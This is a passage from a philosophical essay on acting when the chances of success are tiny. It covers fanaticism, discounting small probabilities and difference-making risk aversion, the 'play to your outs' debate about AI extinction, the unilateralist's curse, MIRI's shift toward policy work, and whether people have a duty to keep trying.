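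Julia Nefsky argues in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. This depends on whether, at the time of the act, the result might still fail to happen at least partly because too few people act in that way. If the petition ends with 600,000 names, no signature was decisive, but people who signed while the total was still in doubt helped to get the treaty. Signing after the government had agreed would not have helped.

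Nefsky's view fits how people ordinarily talk about joint efforts, and it gives a person a reason to join in even if she has no chance of being decisive. But it doesn't settle how strong that reason is. If she has one free evening and could help either of two campaigns, she still needs to know which would benefit more from her help, and that seems to bring back the calculation Nefsky wanted to avoid.

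### Following expected value all the way down

Acting on a 1 in 200,000 chance of saving eight million lives is not especially strange. The problem is that the same reasoning applies to much smaller chances if the possible benefit is large enough, and anyone who counts future generations can easily imagine very large benefits.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor with 2,000 dollars. She can give it to a bednet charity and certainly prevent one death from malaria, or she can fund research into running minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. The research might have a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of success, but success would create infinitely many blissful lives. If she maximizes expected value, she will fund the research and let someone die, even though the research will almost certainly fail.

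Wilkinson defends a view he calls fanaticism. It holds that, however small a probability is and however good a guaranteed result is, some finite prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the guarantee. He shares the intuition that this is wrong, but he thinks rejecting it has worse consequences.

One argument for acting on very small chances doesn't assume that people should maximize expected value. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That seems an excellent trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that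 has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and you die that night.

Suppose that each trade was an improvement, and that if *B* is better than *A* and *C* is better than *B*, then *C* is better than *A*. Then the last ticket is better than the first. Anyone who wants to avoid this conclusion must either give up that principle or refuse one of the trades. Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to accept every trade and timid to refuse one no matter how much larger the prize becomes. They find both options hard to accept and endorse neither.

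To see what is wrong with timidity, suppose that a raffle ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and that if it wins, a machine will save 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to adjust the machine so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99 times in 100 and 999 lives the other time, which is clearly better. Each further adjustment multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 adjustments, a winning ticket saves 10<sup>1003</sup> lives 99 times in 100 and nobody the other time. So a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1003</sup> lives is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. On a timid theory, this conclusion must be false in some case of this kind, even though every adjustment looks like an obvious improvement.

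The usual way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how valuable a result can be. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would come very close to the limit, and compare two coin tosses. The first gives you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10<sup>80</sup> happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The limit could make the first toss better, because the extra happy years would add less value than the extra second of misery would take away. The limit also makes the value of helping people today depend on how well things went long ago in distant galaxies, since a universe that already contains a great deal of good would be near the limit.

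Recklessness has its own problems. The St Petersburg gamble yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so a reckless person who maximizes expected value prefers it to any outcome it could actually yield. Once she learns what she has won, she will want to swap her winnings for a new gamble, however large they are. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has a similar problem unless it violates an even more plausible principle. Under weak further assumptions, a reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward.

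### Rounding small chances down to zero

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes, because maximizing expected utility will sometimes leave people, needlessly and with high probability, poor and close to death. One case he has in mind is Pascal's Mugging. In the version described in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, a stranger promises to use magic to give you a fantastic reward. If the reward is big enough, it seems that you should hand over your money however little you believe him.

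Intuitions about small probabilities are often bad, which is a reason to be cautious about Monton's view, even though it is easy to share. Wilkinson cites a study in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and another in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Few people would defend a cut-off at 1% after thinking about it.

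Monton also disputes the argument, often made in defense of expected value, that gains and losses average out in the long run. He argues that each of us lives only once and makes too few decisions to expect to win very unlikely prizes. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life but less convincing in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people. Similarly, Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people consider the whole series of decisions that a choice belongs to, all but the most risk-averse would want every decision to maximize expected value.

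This works well for road safety, where separate small risks to millions of people add up to a fairly predictable number of deaths. It works less well for extinction, because humanity gets only one result and there is nothing to average it with. And if the chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, all the decisions that humans ever make will probably not include a single success. (Wilkinson thinks the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, which would help, but not many people would want to rest a donation on that.)

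The cut-off is hard to state. Ten more years of happy life could go in an enormous number of slightly different ways, each extremely improbable, so a person who ignored every improbable outcome would ignore all of them. Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring, except to break ties, only the extremes of the range, such as prizes so good that the chance of doing at least that well is below the cut-off. Even then, a chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives that is just below the cut-off is no better than a chance of creating one life that is just above it.

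Someone who ignores risks below a cut-off also ignores the differences between those risks. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) objects that such a person will be indifferent between taking a small risk and a much smaller one, and between risking a bad outcome and running the same risk of a much worse one.

She may also change her mind in predictable and expensive ways. Suppose her cut-off is 1 in 100,000, and she holds a ticket that will save a billion lives if two independent events both happen, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The combined chance is 1 in a million, which is below her cut-off, so she would sell the ticket for a cent. If the first event then happened, the chance would rise to 1 in 1,000, and she would pay a fortune to buy the ticket back.

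Finally, people can divide almost any precaution into steps that each make a negligible difference. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* guesses that crossing a road without looking adds about eight in a million to the risk of an accident. Doing it daily for 60 years would bring the risk to about 16%. One response is to apply the cut-off to the habit instead of the single crossing. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seatbelt this way, as a general commitment that reduces a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100, and concludes that it doesn't commit anyone to large sacrifices on a one-in-a-million chance. That is fair for seatbelts, but one person's lifetime of work against extinction might still lower the risk by only a billionth, while the work of ten million such people would lower it by a percentage point. Whether the cut-off excludes the work depends on whose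 efforts are grouped together, and it isn't obvious why a person should count only her own.

### Which probability has to be small?

Someone who ignores probabilities below a cut-off could apply it to the baseline probability of extinction or to a person's chance of making a difference. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the desire to make a difference* that usually only the second is tiny in such cases.

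Suppose the cut-off is again 1 in 100,000, and someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of survival can raise that chance by a billionth. The probabilities of extinction and survival are both far above the cut-off. If she applies the cut-off to outcomes for humanity, as Beckstead and Thomas's version does, she has no reason to ignore either one, and the extra billionth counts for practically its full value. She can dismiss it only by applying the cut-off to her own influence. If ten million people in her position did that, they would pass up a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of extinction, which would save 80 million lives in expectation.

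If someone puts humanity's baseline chance of survival at one in a million, survival itself falls below her cut-off, so even doubling that chance would matter only as a tie-breaker. A cut-off therefore gives extreme pessimists a reason for inaction that people with little influence don't have.

Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off can also reduce the stakes, if the chance of a future with trillions of people falls below it. But Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that rounding small probabilities down to zero does not undermine longtermism. In any case, the petition is worth signing for the sake of people already alive.

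### Wanting to make a difference

Some people who accept that a long shot has the higher expected value still don't want to take it, because they would hate for their efforts to achieve nothing. Greaves and colleagues call this difference-making risk aversion. A person with this attitude would rather make a moderate difference for certain than take a gamble that makes the same difference on average.

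For example, Evie can give $1,000 to a health charity that very probably does a modest amount of good, or spend it on preventing extinction, where it might have one chance in a trillion trillion of being decisive. She believes preventing extinction has the higher expected value but chooses the health charity because it is "safer". Mustafa thinks one of two health charities is slightly better, but that each has a 50% chance of doing no good. He splits his money between them, which lowers the chance that he achieves nothing to perhaps 25%.

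Evie's choice is safer only for her record as a donor. Someone who was averse to bad outcomes for the world might well give more weight to preventing extinction, since extinction is about as bad an outcome as there is. (Greaves and colleagues note that this kind of risk aversion can point either way.)

They argue that Evie's kind of aversion conflicts with benevolence, which they take to be a preference for whatever makes the world better. In one of their examples, how good the world is depends on a coin toss and on what a person does. This version fills in their example with a small bonus of 2.

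| | World if heads | World if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| *A* | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| *B* | 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 |

*A* gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and *B* gives it an even chance of 10 or 22, so *B* is better for the world. But *A* is certain to make a difference of 10, while *B* may make none. If a person values the difference she makes at its square root, *A* is worth about 3.16 to her and *B* about 2.35, so she chooses *A*. She would choose *B* only if its better outcome were more than 40.

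People who share this aversion can also do worse as a group. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing a tenth of a life, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Each man chooses the safe project because he would hate to save nobody, so together they do 3.8 lives' worth of good. If both had taken the risk, they would certainly have saved four lives, because exactly one of the two risky projects would have succeeded. This resembles work on a large problem where researchers try many approaches and expect only a few to succeed. If every researcher insists on a project that is likely to work, nobody tries the unlikely ones.

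The attitude can also make a high baseline risk seem attractive. Greaves and colleagues describe Jon, who can help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die, and if it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Jon hopes it is severe because he would then save more people, even though more would die. His hope doesn't change what he does, but it is hardly benevolent.

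One reply is that people also want meaningful lives. Someone who spends her career trying to prevent extinction and makes no difference may feel that she sacrificed for nothing, whereas a donor who has saved some children knows that he did something significant. Greaves and colleagues find this wish understandable but doubt that it makes sense for someone whose idea of a meaningful life is to be benevolent, because she would be acting against benevolence in order to pursue it.

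That answer seems right about people who say they are trying to do the most good, but it has much less force against someone who openly wants other things too. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that every departure from benevolence is wrong. A doctor who prefers treating patients to a research project that will probably fail isn't confused if part of what she wants is to see people get better. She would be confused only if she defended her choice as less risky for the world.

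Another reply is that estimates like one in a trillion trillion are mostly guesswork, so preferring projects with a good record is reasonable. But if the estimate is likely to be too high, she should lower it, which requires no aversion to making no difference. If she simply dislikes not knowing the probabilities of her own impact, Greaves and colleagues show that a group of such people can again choose an option that is certain to be worse for the world.

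Rio and Renzo could avoid their mistake by caring about the difference they make together. Their two risky projects would then look perfectly safe. Many people who work on a catastrophe already seem to think this way, and take satisfaction in what their movement achieves as well as in their own share. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only those two men and not everyone, and they suspect this reasoning leads back to ordinary benevolence. But a person may find it much easier to care whether her movement succeeds than to stop caring about making a difference.

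## Should an agent bet on the unlikely cases in which it can succeed?

Someone who thinks humanity will almost certainly fail to prevent a catastrophe might plan as if one of the few hopeful possibilities were true. She reasons that if the problem is too hard, nothing she does will matter, so she may as well assume it is easy and work on whatever would succeed in that case.

This reasoning is partly right, since cases in which every act leads to the same result don't affect which act is best. But the agent should still weight each remaining case by its probability, and a case that looks hopeless may offer a small chance of success that a bad plan could eliminate.

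### Playing to one's outs

Card players reason this way when they are losing. An out is an unlikely development that would let a losing player win. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game Magic: The Gathering, advises a player who is behind to identify her outs and then play as if one will come up. Suppose she can recover only if her next card is End Hostilities, which destroys all the creatures on the table. She can play as usual, or she can prepare for that card by keeping one creature in her hand and sacrificing another to protect her remaining life points.

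| | She doesn't draw End Hostilities | She draws it |
|---|---|---|
| She plays normally | She loses | She will probably lose |
| She prepares for it | She loses | She will probably win |

She gives up nothing by preparing, because without the card she loses whatever she does. If she has a 1 in 40 chance of drawing it, and preparing raises her chance of winning with it from 20% to 60%, her overall chance of winning rises from 0.5% to 1.5%.

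The professional player Craig Jones once won a famous game this way. He was far behind Olivier Ruel when he drew a card that could either destroy Ruel's best creature or damage Ruel. Destroying the creature would only have delayed Jones's defeat by a few turns, though it looked sensible. He used the card to damage Ruel instead, then drew another that dealt the last three points of damage he needed.

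In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) recommends the same approach to extinction from AI. Replying to Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post, he accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is losing badly. He thinks that he and Yudkowsky recommend the same strategy and differ mainly in the attitude they encourage. Because the real world is much more complicated than a card game, he doesn't want people to wait for one particular card. Playing to one's outs might mean mostly looking for them, for example by searching for technical approaches that could work, finding extremely talented researchers, or thinking of policies that would give humanity more time.

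### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky's post had already rejected a cruder version of this idea. He imagines a reader who has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, despite strong arguments that it won't. The reader reasons that if those arguments are right, everyone is dead anyway.

Yudkowsky replies that people who reason like this keep adding assumptions. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they tell themselves that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each 10% likely, is planning for a situation that has only a 0.1% chance of being real, and she has probably lost track of how many assumptions she has made. Yudkowsky says that if there were a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, she could use it only once.

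The habit also stops her from noticing evidence. Bad news about her scheme should make her consider changing it, but she has a standard reason for setting bad news aside, and that reason applies equally well no matter how much bad news she gets.

Yudkowsky's other main objection is that the worlds in which humanity survives probably don't look like the ones she has in mind. He expects that if people are saved, it will be because something turned out to be easier in a way nobody predicted, and people who had kept a realistic view were ready to use it. He also expects most surprises to be bad. When engineers are wrong about how a rocket works, it usually explodes, and it hardly ever flies better than planned.

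He even says that if a scheme in such an untested field seems at first to have a 40% chance of working, its real chance is zero. That is too harsh as a general rule, but some discount is reasonable, because a person who picks the best-looking of many schemes has probably overestimated its chances.

### Not knowing the deck

A Magic player knows which cards are in her deck, so she can often list every way she could still win, but nobody can do this for humanity. One of Ladish's readers warns that an apparent out may not be real, and that the outs a person knows about may be only a small share of the total. While playing to those, she may ruin others she hasn't noticed.

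Another reader adds that one out might be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case ordinary good play is better than almost any special preparation. He concludes that people should hardly ever play to their outs, and that if the advice is really to learn more about the situation, they should drop the card-game language.

Ladish replies that finding outs is hard but unavoidable. He expects that in most worlds where humanity survives, some people worked out how it could win and then acted on that. He doesn't claim to know of any outs, but he thinks he knows some things an out might require, and he works on those.

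He also distinguishes comfortable assumptions from conditions that must hold if humanity is to survive. Suppose survival requires a technical breakthrough, a treaty and competent enforcement of the treaty, and each is independently 10% likely. The chance of all three is 0.1%. A researcher who can raise the chance of the breakthrough from 10% to 20% would raise the chance of survival to 0.2%. This can be a good use of her time even though she expects the rest to fail. She would go wrong only if she treated the treaty and its enforcement as certain, because she would then think her work adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, when it adds 0.1.

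This answers Yudkowsky's point about multiplying assumptions, but not the worry about damage to outs that nobody has noticed. On that worry, Ladish and his critics disagree more about what people will do than about decision theory. Ladish thinks the shortage of people trying to come up with good plans is a bigger problem than dangerous plans. A critic replies that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. If the average dangerous plan does 20 times as much harm as the average good plan does good, a slogan does net good only if it inspires more than 20 good plans for each dangerous one. Ladish accepts that this concern is legitimate, but thinks people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

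### Where the argument breaks

Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of survival, and a group has a plan that relies on an assumption with a 2% chance of being true. If the assumption is true, the plan will raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. If it is false, the plan will lower it by one point, perhaps because it uses up money and public trust that other projects need. A group that simply took the assumption for granted would think it had an excellent plan. Overall, though, the plan changes the chance of survival by

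$$0.02 \times 20 - 0.98 \times 1 = -0.58$$

percentage points, from 5% to 4.42%. To be worth carrying out, it would need an assumption with at least a 1 in 21 chance of being true, or about 4.8%.

The Magic player could ignore the cases in which she didn't draw her card, because she was certain to lose in all of them. But the cases in which this group's assumption is false account for 4.9 of the five percentage points in humanity's chance of survival, so the group can't ignore them.

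In the sound version of the argument, the agent multiplies the probability of each case by the difference the act would make there, counting losses as well as gains, and adds up the results. An unlikely case can still determine the choice if the difference there is big enough. But the agent must also compare its plan with other uses of its time.

| Plan | Change if the assumption is true (2%) | Change if it is false (98%) | Overall change |
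|---|---|---|---|
| The original plan | +20 points | −1 point | −0.58 points |
| The same plan without the harm | +20 points | none | +0.40 points |
| Work that helps in either case | +0.5 points | +0.5 points | +0.50 points |

If the assumption is true, the harmless version of the plan does 40 times as much good as the ordinary work, but it is still slightly worse overall.

Such plans are especially bad when different people commit to different ones, as one of Ladish's readers pointed out in explaining Yudkowsky's view. If five groups each carried out a plan like the original one, but on a different assumption, and the effects added together, humanity's chance of survival would fall from 5% to about 2%.

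### When a wider spread of results helps

A gamble that is bad on average can be the best response to a losing position. For example, a hockey team that is behind late in a game can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) used scoring rates from the National Hockey League's 2015–16 season to work out when a team should do this.

| | Losing team's chance of scoring in 10 seconds | Opponent's chance |
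|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper stays | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Goalkeeper leaves | 1.97% | 4.30% |

Taking the goalkeeper off triples the losing team's chance of scoring, but it makes the opponent's chance more than six times as high, so on average the team will finish further behind. But a team gets no points in the standings for a loss, whether it loses by one goal or two. At these rates, a team that is one goal behind with a minute left has about a 10% chance of equalizing before its opponent scores if it takes the goalkeeper off, and about a 4% chance if it doesn't. With 20 minutes left, the team does better to keep its goalkeeper on, because it then has about a 40% chance of scoring the next goal, compared with about 31% without one.

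To find the best moment to switch, Asness and Brown start at the end of the game and work backwards in steps of ten seconds. At each step they compare taking the goalkeeper off with leaving him on, assuming that the team makes the best choice at every later step. They find that a team should take him off with 6:10 left if it is one goal behind, 13:00 if it is two behind, and 23:40 if it is three behind, which is before the last of the three periods has even started. A team that is four goals behind can do it at any time. Coaches usually wait until about the last minute. (Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* gives the times as 5:40, 11:40 and 17:40, but those come from an earlier draft that contained a data error.)

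The best time to remove the goalkeeper depends on the model. For a team one goal behind, the other studies that Asness and Brown list recommend doing it with between about a minute and a half and eight minutes left, but they agree that coaches wait too long. Even if the extra attacker were a quarter less likely to produce a goal, Asness and Brown would take the goalkeeper off with about four minutes left.

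Choosing the option with the wider spread of results because the average result isn't good enough is called variance-seeking. It makes sense when only reaching some threshold counts and the average result falls short of it. Suppose the results follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely they spread, and success means reaching at least $T$. The probability of success is then

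$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - T}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The table shows the chance of reaching a threshold of 100.

| Average result | Standard deviation | Chance of reaching 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 2.3% |
| 80 | 20 | 15.9% |
| 70 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 110 | 10 | 84.1% |
| 110 | 20 | 69.1% |

Someone who averages 80 does better with a wider spread, even if it lowers her average to 70. Someone who averages 110 should avoid one because he will probably succeed without it.

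Asness and Brown think coaches wait partly because their careers depend on looking competent as well as winning. A coach who takes his goalkeeper off with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 will face harsh criticism, while one who loses 2–1 can say his players were unlucky. People who work on a likely catastrophe could be too cautious for the same reason. An official may find it safer to keep proposing modest measures that nobody could blame her for, even if she knows they will almost certainly fail.

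### Is there really nothing to lose?

A hockey team that is two goals behind with a minute left has practically nothing to lose. People who expect a catastrophe are rarely in that position, though they sometimes say they are.

Asness and Brown's advice depends on the fact that losing a hockey game by five goals is hardly worse than losing by one. Catastrophes, however, vary in how bad they are. Suppose an epidemic will kill a million people unless doctors stop it, and the cautious treatment has a 5% chance of stopping it. An experimental treatment has a 10% chance, but if it fails, three million people will die. The experimental treatment doubles the chance of success, but it raises the expected number of deaths from 950,000 to 2.7 million. It would be the better choice only if its failure killed fewer than about 1,056,000 people.

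The harm done in trying to prevent extinction still matters, even if extinction, like losing a hockey game, doesn't come in degrees. One of Ladish's readers observes that in many games the worst win is better than the best loss, whereas in life a drastic measure might be worth a great deal of pain if it improved humanity's chances by 2%, but not if it improved them by 0.02%. The advice to play to one's outs makes this easy to overlook, because following it means taking the best available out, however poor. Ladish says that playing to one's outs doesn't justify bad plans, and that most crazy or violent plans are very unlikely to work. The reader thinks this misses the point, which is whether the plans with the best chance are among the crazy ones.

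A gamble may also harm people other than the person who chooses it. Suppose a bank has 95 million dollars and owes its depositors 100 million, so its owners will get nothing if it closes. They could bet the money on an investment that has a 20% chance of leaving the bank with 120 million and an 80% chance of leaving it with 60 million. The owners would gain 4 million on average, but the depositors' expected repayment would fall from 95 million to 68 million. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Someone who gambles to prevent extinction would herself die if it happened, but if her attempt caused a war or an economic collapse, much of the harm could fall on people who never agreed to the gamble.

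An agent with a poor chance of success can still lose that chance by gambling. If humanity has a 5% chance of survival, a gamble that succeeds 3% of the time and otherwise leaves no chance of survival would lose 160 million lives in expectation. People are most likely to accept such a gamble when they treat the 5% as zero.

Finally, the estimate might be wrong. A hockey coach can look at the score and the clock, but someone estimating humanity's chance of survival has no such check. Suppose she puts that chance at 1%, and a drastic act would make it 3% in any situation. If the chance without the act could really be 50%, the act could also lower it to 3%. She should not do it if she gives that possibility a probability of more than about 4%. The chance that the situation is hopeful, which was earlier a reason for a pessimist to work harder, is also a reason for her to be careful.

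### The unilateralist's curse

These difficulties get worse when many people could each take the drastic step alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each of them can carry out an initiative alone and will do so if she judges that its benefits outweigh its harms. Their judgments are right on average, but each contains a random error. A harmful initiative will therefore go ahead if even one person overestimates its value by enough, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

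Suppose the true value of the initiative is −1, and the errors in people's estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of making an error greater than 1 and wrongly judging the initiative to be good. If $N$ people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is $1 - 0.84^N$.

| People able to act alone | Chance that at least one of them acts |
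|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimates the item's value. In one of their examples, any of 20 advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead. In a historical case, many people could have introduced rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who brought in a dozen or two in 1859.

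Very pessimistic people are particularly likely to take drastic measures that make survival less likely. Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of survival, and a drastic measure would reduce it to 10%. The measure will appeal only to people who believe the chance without it is below 10%. If any one of them can take it alone, the people who most underestimate humanity's chances will decide for everyone.

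The same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can block something good. If every country must ratify a treaty, one government that underestimates the treaty's value can stop it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They could begin by sharing their information and reasoning. If that doesn't settle the matter, each can ask what she would conclude if she learned that she was the most enthusiastic person in the group, much as a careful bidder lowers his bid. In a version of the model where initiatives are as often good as bad, if only one person can act, she should do so whenever her estimate of the initiative's value is above zero. If four people can act, each should wait for an estimate of about 1. The group could also vote and abide by the result,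 or each member could act only if she thinks a majority would agree. Neither of these two rules requires anyone to change her mind about the initiative.

*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* considers people who learn from what others do. If nineteen governments could have cooled the planet and chose not to, the twentieth has some evidence that doing so is a bad idea. A reader of the post remarks that taking account of this evidence is itself a way of following the principle of conformity.

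The main objection to the principle is that many admirable people in history have ignored it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most others with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear the principle would have done more good than harm in the past, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession against them. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in earlier centuries were often too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse may have helped by offsetting that deference.

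This is a good objection to a general rule of conformity, but it has less force when an act could destroy humanity's remaining chance of survival, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake. Someone who publishes an argument or campaigns for a treaty isn't in this position, since she has to persuade other people before anything drastic happens.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI has changed what it works on while remaining very pessimistic. For most of its history it focused on technical research to make very capable AI safe. In late 2020 it reported that a research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In early 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy, public communication and technical governance research over its technical safety research. Its main aim is now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

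MIRI gave two reasons for its shift to policy work. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and during 2023 the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. It still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. MIRI also thought the overall situation was slightly less bleak than a year before, so the shift can be explained by a new view of where its own work could make a difference, not by greater pessimism about humanity's prospects.

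MIRI didn't need to assume that governments would agree to a halt. It compared several small chances and chose the one that seemed largest. In case governments weren't ready for a halt, it also proposed the less ambitious step of building the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. That would be useful in many situations, even if MIRI is too pessimistic, since governments that are able to stop AI development don't have to do so.

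The new strategy has drawbacks too. One member of MIRI dissented, arguing that research was the organization's greatest strength in the longer term, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical work. If so, the move would have lowered the chance of success in cases where technical work could have helped. A halt would also give up a lot if the danger turned out to be small. MIRI says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

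In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. MIRI's governance researchers also drafted an international agreement that year. At the end of the year, MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect confidently. A MIRI employee told potential donors to expect high variance, with many projects that come to nothing and an occasional great success. Seeking variance this way is much safer than a desperate gamble, because a book that nobody reads wastes money and time but barely affects humanity's other chances.

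MIRI was still following this strategy in the autumn of 2026. It had started a channel for AI news and analysis, and in October it updated a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI. In a post from that period, MIRI wrote that the global conversation about AI had begun, and mentioned calls for a possible slowdown from AI company chiefs and more than a thousand employees. Those calls make the decision to work on persuasion look better than it did in early 2024, although it is hard to tell how much MIRI contributed to them.

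## Is there a duty to keep trying when success is unlikely?

MIRI took up policy work although it thought the work would probably fail. Would its staff have done anything wrong by taking ordinary jobs instead? A person can have good reasons to attempt something without being obliged to, but very bad odds don't always cancel an obligation. Someone who sees a boy fall into a river should at least throw him a rope, even if the current will probably carry him out of reach.

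### What "ought implies can" excuses

Many philosophers accept the principle, usually traced to Immanuel Kant, that "ought" implies "can". Nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do, so if no one could deflect a particular asteroid, no one has a duty to deflect it.

Suppose a lifeguard has a 5% chance of reaching a drowning man in time. She can't ensure that he lives, so by the principle that "ought" implies "can", she has no duty to ensure it. But she can swim out to him, so the principle doesn't excuse her from trying. It would be a poor defence to say afterwards that she would probably have been too late.

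If a rescuer can see that the man in the sea is already dead, her duty lapses, because she owed the attempt to him and it can no longer do him any good. It may also lapse if the sea is so rough that she would probably drown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) notes that it is natural to think people must defend others against attack unless doing so requires too great a sacrifice, and the same seems true of rescues. The less likely a rescue is to succeed, the less the rescuer has to sacrifice. She should ruin her clothes for a 5% chance of saving a stranger, but perhaps not lose an arm.

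Nobody fails in her duty by not using a remedy she couldn't have known about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man under attack who could escape through a hidden trapdoor but has no evidence that it exists, and it seems wrong to count the trapdoor among his options. But if someone who knows of no way to reduce a risk is able to look for one, her not knowing doesn't excuse her from looking.

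Not everyone accepts the principle that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. If you promise to meet a friend for lunch and forget, you have plausibly failed in a duty, even if you had no control over forgetting. On this view, inability may excuse a person from blame without removing the duty. A lifeguard has a duty to attempt a rescue whether or not the principle is true.

### What different theories demand

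Consequentialists think people ought to do whatever has the best expected results, counting their own interests the same as anyone else's. On this view, whether someone has a duty to try depends on how much good and how much harm trying can be expected to do. Suppose a rescuer has a 5% chance of saving a stranger, and nothing but their two lives is at stake. She must go if her own risk of dying is 4%, and she must not go if it is 6%. Most people would say she may decide for herself in both cases.

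Critics often object that consequentialism demands too much, such as giving away a large part of one's savings to the poor. It may demand even more if future generations count, since people should then spend their wealth on reducing existential risk if the risk is high and invest it for their descendants if it is low. Thorstad suggests in *High risk, low reward* that pessimism weakens this extra demand. If the risk stays high in later centuries, both reducing it now and saving for the future bring less expected benefit. At a risk of 20% per century, there is only about an 11% chance that anyone will be alive in ten centuries to use the savings.

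Thorstad's point mostly changes who should benefit from a consequentialist's sacrifices, not how large those sacrifices must be. The consequentialist might have to pay for malaria nets instead of reducing the risk of extinction. The point also does little to weaken the duty of someone who expects extinction within 20 years and could make it less likely, because most of the people she would save are already alive.

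Kant wrote in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that a good will would shine like a jewel even if it achieved nothing, as long as it used every means in its power and didn't merely wish. So failure doesn't make an effort less worthy, although holding back might. Kant's duty to help others is less demanding than this sounds, because it leaves a person considerable freedom to choose whom to help and how much. Stricter duties come from promises and roles. An engineer whose job is to inspect a dam owes the inspection to the people living below it, even if he expects the owners to ignore his report.

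A virtue ethicist asks what a good person would do. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* asks this too, and answers that a good person doesn't quit and retire to the countryside, because nobody can be certain enough of doom to rule out a miracle. This suggests that a good person who *was* certain could retire. The essay also says that consequences ultimately determine what is virtuous, and that virtues are just easier for people to think with. Aristotle would not have put it that way, but he distinguished courage from rashness, and telling them apart also requires some judgement about the odds. None of these theories makes the chance of success irrelevant, though a Kantian or a virtue ethicist can more easily explain why a failed attempt was still admirable.

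### The Warsaw Ghetto uprising

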